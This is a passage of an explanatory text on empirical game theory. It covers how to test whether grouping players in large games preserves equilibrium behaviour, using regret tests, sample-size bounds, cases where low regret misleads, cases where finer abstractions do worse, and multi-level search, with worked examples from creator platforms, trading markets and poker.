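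its own quality / (total quality of all creators + AI quality due to other creators).

Large creators lose more to a stronger AI, so they are more reluctant to share. Suppose one creator has a quality of 10 and nine others have a quality of 1, the AI's quality equals the total quality shared, and ρ is 0.2. The nine small creators share. The large one does not, because its threshold is 10/(19 + 9), or about 0.36, which is higher than ρ.

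If an analyst merged all ten creators into a group with an average quality of 1.9, the threshold would be at most 0.1 and everyone would share. In the full game, the large creator would then receive about 31.6 per cent of the traffic revenue, but it could get 35.7 per cent by withholding its content. Keinan and Ben-Porat avoid this problem by keeping every creator separate. They prove that if all creators must share, there is exactly one equilibrium for each value of ρ, and they use this result to search for values at which creators would share voluntarily.

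*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) takes the opposite approach and assumes infinitely many creators and consumers, spread over a space of tastes. Creators can make content to their own taste by hand, at a cost, or use AI for free and accept whatever style it produces. Creators with the same taste face the same choice, so each taste works like an infinitely large group, and the model never merges creators with different tastes. Applying the model to a real platform would still introduce error because the groups there are finite.

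A version with two styles, A and B, shows why the tastes should be kept separate. Half of the consumers and half of the creators prefer each style. The AI produces A 80 per cent of the time, and making an item by hand costs 0.3. To find an item's revenue, divide the share of consumers who want its style by the share of content in that style, then take the square root. Creators keep all of this revenue. In equilibrium, all the creators who prefer A use AI, and so do about 68 per cent of those who prefer B. Only about a third of the content is in style B, although half of the consumers want it, so an item in style B earns about 1.24 and one in style A about 0.86.

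If the styles were merged into a single group, every item would earn 1, and every creator would use AI because it is free. If all creators followed this strategy in the full game, only 20 per cent of the content would be in style B. A creator who prefers B could then earn about 1.28 after costs by working by hand, instead of 0.95 with AI. The merged model would also be useless for studying Chaimanowong's proposed remedy, a bonus for items whose revenue passes a threshold. The bonus encourages handmade work in neglected styles without requiring the platform to detect AI, but it depends on revenue differences that disappear when the styles are merged.

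## How can one test whether a grouping preserves equilibrium behaviour?

In the model with two styles of content, an analyst can reject the merged group just by comparing what one creator would earn with AI and by hand. This is easy because the model has a formula for every payoff. In most games where grouping players is worthwhile, the analyst has only a simulator and must estimate such comparisons from many simulated plays.

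### A test in the full game

Suppose an analyst has sorted a hundred sellers into groups of 50, 25, 15 and 10. Each seller has five pricing strategies, and solving the reduced game has given one mixed strategy for each group. The analyst could test the result as follows.

1. Decide how much regret is acceptable before seeing any results. A seller who would spend 2 per cent of its income on changing its prices will probably not do so to gain 1 per cent.
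2. Give every seller its group's strategy and simulate the full game many times, with all hundred sellers.
3. Pick sellers at random from every group and add the ones that fit their group worst. Let each of them try all five strategies, one seller at a time, while the other 99 keep to the lifted profile.
4. Report the average and maximum regret, both for each group and for the whole market.
5. Compare the sellers' total payoff, and how often they use each strategy, with the predictions of the reduced game.
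6. Repeat the test with other groupings.
7. Apply the whole method to a small version of the market that a computer can solve exactly.

The average in step 4 must weight each group by its size. Suppose regret is 0.01 for every seller in the three larger groups and 0.2 for every seller in the smallest. If the analyst tests ten sellers from each group and averages the forty results, the estimate is 0.0575, but the true average over the hundred sellers is 0.029. The maximum regret of 0.2 shows that some sellers have a strong reason to change strategy, which is hard to see from either average because only the ten sellers in the smallest group are affected.

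Step 5 can reveal errors that regret does not measure. For example, the twins reduction found a good strategy for the twelve creators but predicted three times their real audience. Strategy frequencies are most informative when calculated separately for each kind of seller, because the total may look right even if one kind discounts too often and another too rarely.

For step 6, the analyst can change the number of groups, restart k-means from different centres, or sort the sellers at random into groups of the same sizes. If the random groups do just as well, the differences between sellers hardly matter, and a single group may be enough.

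A small version of a game can overstate or understate the regret that a grouping causes in the full game. In the creator game, the regret of the twins reduction almost vanishes as the game grows, while that of the two-block reduction rises slightly. An analyst should therefore solve small versions of several sizes and check how the regret changes with size.

The analyst also has to decide whether to measure regret before or after players draw their actions. Chen and colleagues study both. In the symmetric equilibrium of the creator game, regret is zero before the draw, but afterwards the creator with the most to gain could add about 31 users on average, nearly a third of a typical audience, by changing topic. Regret after the draw matters if creators can see which topics the others chose and then switch.

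### How many simulations the test needs

If the analyst tests ten sellers from each of the four groups with five strategies each, there are 200 deviation payoffs to estimate. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of n independent samples is off by t or more with probability at most

2 × exp(−2nt²).

To be 95 per cent sure that none of the 200 estimates is off by more than 0.05, it is enough to allow each one a failure probability of 0.05/200. The number of samples per payoff is then

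n = ln(2 × 200/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = ln(8,000)/0.005 ≈ 1,797.4,

which rounds up to 1,798, or 359,600 samples in total. If each sample needed its own ten-minute simulation, as in the trading competition, this would take nearly seven years on one machine.

Regret is the difference between two payoffs, so if each payoff estimate can be off by 0.05, estimated regret can be off by 0.1. An estimate of 0.03 therefore means the true regret could be as high as 0.13. Estimating regret to within 0.05 requires payoffs accurate to 0.025, which takes 7,190 samples per payoff.

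The test often needs much less computation in practice, because one simulation of the lifted profile gives a payoff for every seller. If each group's strategy chooses each of the five prices with equal probability, 10,000 simulations will almost certainly give each of the forty sellers at least 1,798 plays of every price. A price that a group never uses still needs separate simulations, with one seller trying it at a time, because all the other sellers must keep to the lifted profile.

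Another way to reduce the number of simulation runs might be to test two strategies with the same random events, such as the same customers arriving on the same days. This works when chance affects both strategies' payoffs similarly. In the creator game it would increase the number of runs needed, because a random draw that sends many rivals to A lowers the payoff from A and raises the payoff from B.

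*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, 2021) also develops guarantees that hold within a stated error and with a stated probability, for approximate equilibria found by learning a whole game from sampled payoffs. But learning a whole game takes far more samples than testing one profile. Even if all hundred sellers were interchangeable, the game would have about 22 million payoffs. By the same formula, each payoff would need about 4,100 samples, for a total of about 91 billion.

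Finding the few sellers with high regret can be harder than estimating any one seller's regret. If 1 per cent of the sellers in a very large group have high regret, a random sample of ten has less than a 10 per cent chance of including one of them. A 95 per cent chance requires 299 sellers. With five strategies per seller, that means estimating 1,495 payoffs, which takes about 3.3 million samples at 2,200 per payoff. Random sampling would probably miss a single unusual seller among a thousand, so step 3 adds the sellers that fit their group worst.

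Noise creates the opposite problem, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose all five strategies earn the same, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The highest estimate will be about 0.023 above the true value on average, so the seller will seem to have regret when it has none. The analyst can avoid this by using one set of simulations to choose the most promising alternative and a fresh set to measure its gain.

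### Measuring regret in the wrong game

The test has to use the original players and payoffs. An analyst can convert a game between different players into one between identical players, which is easier to solve with a single group. Zhang (2020), in *Complexity Aspects of Fundamental Questions in Polynomial Optimization*, shows how poorly such a conversion can preserve approximate equilibria. In one version of Zhang's example, the first player chooses a row, the second chooses a column, and the table gives their payoffs in that order.

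| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.01, 0.0001 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the converted game, either player can choose any of the four actions. If one picks a row and the other a column, they get the payoffs in the table. If both pick rows or both pick columns, they get nothing. The players are now interchangeable, so they can share a strategy. Any exact equilibrium with a shared strategy gives an exact equilibrium of the original game, in which the first player uses the row part of the strategy and the second uses the column part.

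But suppose both players choose top about 99 per cent of the time and left about 1 per cent. The regret of this profile in the converted game is only 0.0098. In the original game, the profile becomes top for the first player and left for the second. The first player gets 0.01 but could get 1 by choosing bottom, so the regret is 0.99.

The mistake looks small in the converted game because choosing bottom instead of top helps only if the opponent has picked a column, which happens about 1 per cent of the time. A seller's mistake can look small for the same reason in a grouped market if the analyst treats the seller's type as random and measures regret before the type is known. If 1 per cent of sellers are importers, an importer's regret of 0.5 adds only 0.005 to the expected regret. The analyst should therefore measure each seller's regret with its type fixed.

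### What low regret leaves open

Even when the analyst measures regret correctly, a profile with low regret can be far from an exact equilibrium. Suppose a hundred people share a park, and each can take their litter home or drop it. Taking it home lowers a person's own payoff by 0.01, while dropping it lowers every other person's payoff by 0.01. If everyone takes their litter home, each person's payoff is 0.99.

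If everyone takes their litter home, the maximum regret is 0.01, which is low enough to pass almost any test. But each person always gains 0.01 by dropping litter, so the only exact equilibrium is for all hundred to drop it, which leaves each with a payoff of 0.01. The two profiles differ in every person's action and in almost all of their total payoff. Low regret means that nobody can gain much by leaving a profile, but here it is a poor guide to how people would behave if they responded to very small gains.

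A profile can also pass with zero regret while the analyst misses other equilibria. In the project that needs six contributors out of ten, nobody contributing is an exact equilibrium. Testing that profile would not reveal the two symmetric equilibria in which people contribute. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* warns that the search method can cause the same problem. The market study it examines used replicator dynamics, which starts from a random mixture of strategies and repeatedly raises the probability of those that do well. This method is fast but may never reach some equilibria, and those may have different consequences for the market.

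Starting the search from many different mixtures helps find other equilibria. The analyst can also start the full game from quite different profiles, let players switch one at a time to their best response, and see whether they settle on a new profile. If they do, that profile may suggest a different grouping. Neither method can rule out other equilibria.

### Strategies outside the tested set

A regret test covers only the strategies that the analyst includes. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* looked for better strategies in the financial market with 25 traders and a market maker, which deviation-preserving reduction had approximated with five traders. The traders had 13 simple strategies. Each time a trader arrived at the market, a coin toss decided whether it would buy or sell, and it then asked for a profit drawn at random from a fixed range.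 The strategies differed in this range and in how readily the trader accepted a smaller profit from an existing offer.

There was reason to doubt the reduction. In the full market, a trader faces 24 opponents who may split between two strategies in any way. The reduced game uses only splits in multiples of six, such as 12 and 12 or 18 and 6, so an unusual payoff at any other split would go unnoticed. If all traders mix equally between the two strategies, the splits it uses occur only about 18 per cent of the time.

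The study replaced one trader in the full market with a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. The other 24 traders and the market maker played the equilibrium from the reduced game. The program's inputs were the gain from trading immediately and the time left, and it learned how much profit to ask for in each situation. It trained on up to 100,000 simulated markets. Like the other traders, it had to buy or sell according to the coin toss.

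As a control, the study also trained the program against traders who used an arbitrary mixture of two strategies. The best average payoffs from the main learning method, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, were as follows.

| Average visits per trader | Equilibrium strategy | Learned against it | Arbitrary strategy | Learned against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.7 | 65.6 ± 2.6 | 54.7 | 61.1 ± 2.7 |
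| 2 | 231.9 | 242.2 ± 13 | 193.5 | 231.9 ± 13 |
| 5 | 426.7 | 422.7 ± 21 | 431.7 | 471.9 ± 21 |

The program never did significantly better than the equilibrium strategies, but it improved on the arbitrary ones by 9 to 20 per cent. This control matters because a failed search for a better strategy is good evidence only if the same search succeeds when a better strategy exists. A third, slower learning method earned about 245 in the market with five visits, while choosing actions at random earned 382, so its failure to beat the equilibrium there provides very little evidence about the equilibrium.

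The phrase "no significant improvement" may also make the results sound more precise than they are. With two visits per trader, a gain of about 10 per cent over the equilibrium strategy is still within the learned strategy's confidence interval. Some learned strategies looked better at first but did no better when simulated again, which is a problem with choosing the best of many noisy estimates.

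When the program could choose whether to buy or sell, it earned 32 to 85 per cent more than the equilibrium strategy. The comparison was unfair because the other traders still had to follow the coin toss. But if real traders can choose, the equilibrium from the reduced game is far from stable in the real market.

Wright and Wellman (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, later trained programs that took account of how likely a trade was to go through and how favourable the current prices were. These programs beat the equilibrium strategies while staying within the rules, but well-chosen simple strategies earned nearly as much. So the earlier equilibrium was probably not exact, though its regret seems to have been small even against much more flexible strategies.

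If a search finds a better strategy, the analyst can add it to the list and solve the game again. According to the 2016 study, Schvartzman and Wellman did this for a similar market in 2009, repeating it until their program found nothing better. In a grouped game, the new strategy should become available to every member of the group. For example, one seller may profit from being the first to discount, while the whole group would lose if every member did.

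Even a thorough search tests a profile only within the simulator. As Wellman and colleagues note in their survey, a simulator is itself a model and may only approximate the real situation. If the simulator misrepresents buyers' behaviour, a profile with no regret in the simulation may still be a poor guide to the market.

### When a finer model does worse

If a grouping fails the test, trying a finer one often helps, but it can also make the result worse. Researchers noticed this in poker, where they usually solved a simplified game and presumed that the resulting strategy would be strong in the full game. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, showed that a strategy from a more detailed version can be weaker in the full game than one from a cruder version.

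A simple two-player game shows how this can happen. The first player chooses either safe, which always pays 0, or bold, which wins 1 if the second player chooses X and loses 5 if the second player chooses Y. Whatever one player wins, the other loses. Solving a crude model that includes only safe and X gives safe, which cannot lose. A finer model adds bold but still omits Y, the opponent's best reply to it. Solving that model gives bold, which loses 5 in the full game if the opponent chooses Y.

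In a zero-sum game like this, extra options for the first player would not lower the payoff it can guarantee if the model included all of the opponent's options. Refining one part of the model while another stays crude can lower that payoff.

Groups of players can cause the same problem. Suppose two shops and two cafés each decide whether to open on Sundays, and staying closed always pays 0. The first shop would gain 1 by opening, and the second would lose 2. If both shops are closed, either café would lose 1 by opening. If at least one shop is open, the café next door would gain 10 by opening, while the café across town would lose 4.

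With one group of shops and one group of cafés, the average shop would lose 0.5 by opening, so both shops and both cafés stay closed. The maximum regret is 1, for the first shop. If the analyst puts the shops in separate groups but keeps the cafés together, the first shop opens. The average café now gains 3 by opening, so both cafés open, and the one across town has a regret of 4. The finer grouping raises the maximum regret from 1 to 4 and the average from 0.25 to 1. Separating the cafés as well would reduce both the maximum and the average regret to zero.

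Yet the finer grouping is closer to the equilibrium in both actions and total payoff. It gives three of the four businesses their equilibrium action, while the coarser one does so for only two. Total payoff is 11 in the equilibrium, 7 with the finer grouping and 0 with the coarser one. An analyst who looked only at regret would choose the coarser grouping, which is a good reason to report payoffs and actions as well.

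As in poker, a finer model is not always better when players are grouped. In the bar with five places, for example, five blocks did worse than two. The poker result does not show how often finer groupings are worse, because poker is zero-sum and its models merge situations instead of players.

There is also some evidence from games in which both players can gain. In *Selecting Robust Strategies Based on Abstracted Game Models*, Veliz and Kiekintveld (2015) ran tournaments on more than 300 two-player games, with 18 automated players and four levels of simplification, including none. One simplification method kept only the strategies that did best against an opponent choosing at random. Another used k-means to merge strategies with similar payoffs, and players then chose at random within a merged set.

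Keeping only the best strategies sometimes gave players higher payoffs than using the full game, but this does not show that their regret was lower. If two sellers both leave price cuts out of their models, both may earn more, although each could gain by cutting its price. Veliz and Kiekintveld also found that Nash equilibria of simplified games worked well when one player's gain was the other's loss, but were unreliable in other games.

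The problem arose partly because the two players could simplify the same game differently. In one example, each player reduced four actions to two and found a unique equilibrium, but the actions they chose gave both of them the worst possible payoff. This can happen when two firms each group the market in their own way and act on the results, but not when one analyst solves a single grouped game and assigns everybody's strategy.

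### Searching at several levels of detail

Since no single level of detail is reliably best, an analyst can use several. Brown and Sandholm point out in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* that the choice is also circular, because it is hard to know which actions a simplified game needs without solving the full game, and solving the full game is infeasible without simplifying it first. For games with many actions, they propose simplifying and solving at the same time. Choosing groups is circular in the same way when the boundary between them depends on the equilibrium, as with Carmona's bridges.

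*Navigating in a Space of Game Views* (Wellman and Mayo, 2025) treats any model of a game as one view among many. The analyst solves one view, uses the result to choose the next, and continues until a stopping rule applies. One method that fits this description fixes the strategies of all players except one, finds that player's best response, and then moves to the next player. If a full round passes with no change, the result is a pure equilibrium. If the players return to an earlier set of strategies after changing them, the method is cycling.

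Wellman and Mayo apply the idea to player reduction by changing the number of reduced players during the search, which could save work. In a game with 100 interchangeable players and five strategies, the twins reduction needs 25 full-game profiles, and a ten-player deviation-preserving reduction needs 3,575. If the twins solution uses only two of the strategies, the analyst can start the ten-player level by limiting the opponents to those two. There are ten ways to divide nine reduced opponents between two strategies, and the remaining player can try all five, so 50 profiles are enough to find a new equilibrium and check it against the three unused strategies. If one of those gives a higher payoff, the analyst adds it for the opponents too, and the total at this level rises to 275.

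A search like this can still go wrong if the first level yields the wrong strategies. A strategy that benefits a player only when many others adopt it, such as joining a new network, will look unattractive to a player who tries it alone. Starting from several solutions of the coarse game, or sometimes returning to a coarser level, makes this mistake less likely. In the trading competition, for example, Wellman and colleagues would have missed every two-block equilibrium they found if they had kept only the one-block winner.

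In computational experiments, Wellman and Mayo found that moving between levels lets analysts flexibly trade computing time against accuracy. This supports using several levels as a search method but does not identify a best sequence of levels. They think current methods generally cannot find the best possible model of a game, although comparing several models can help because one may be strong where another is weak.
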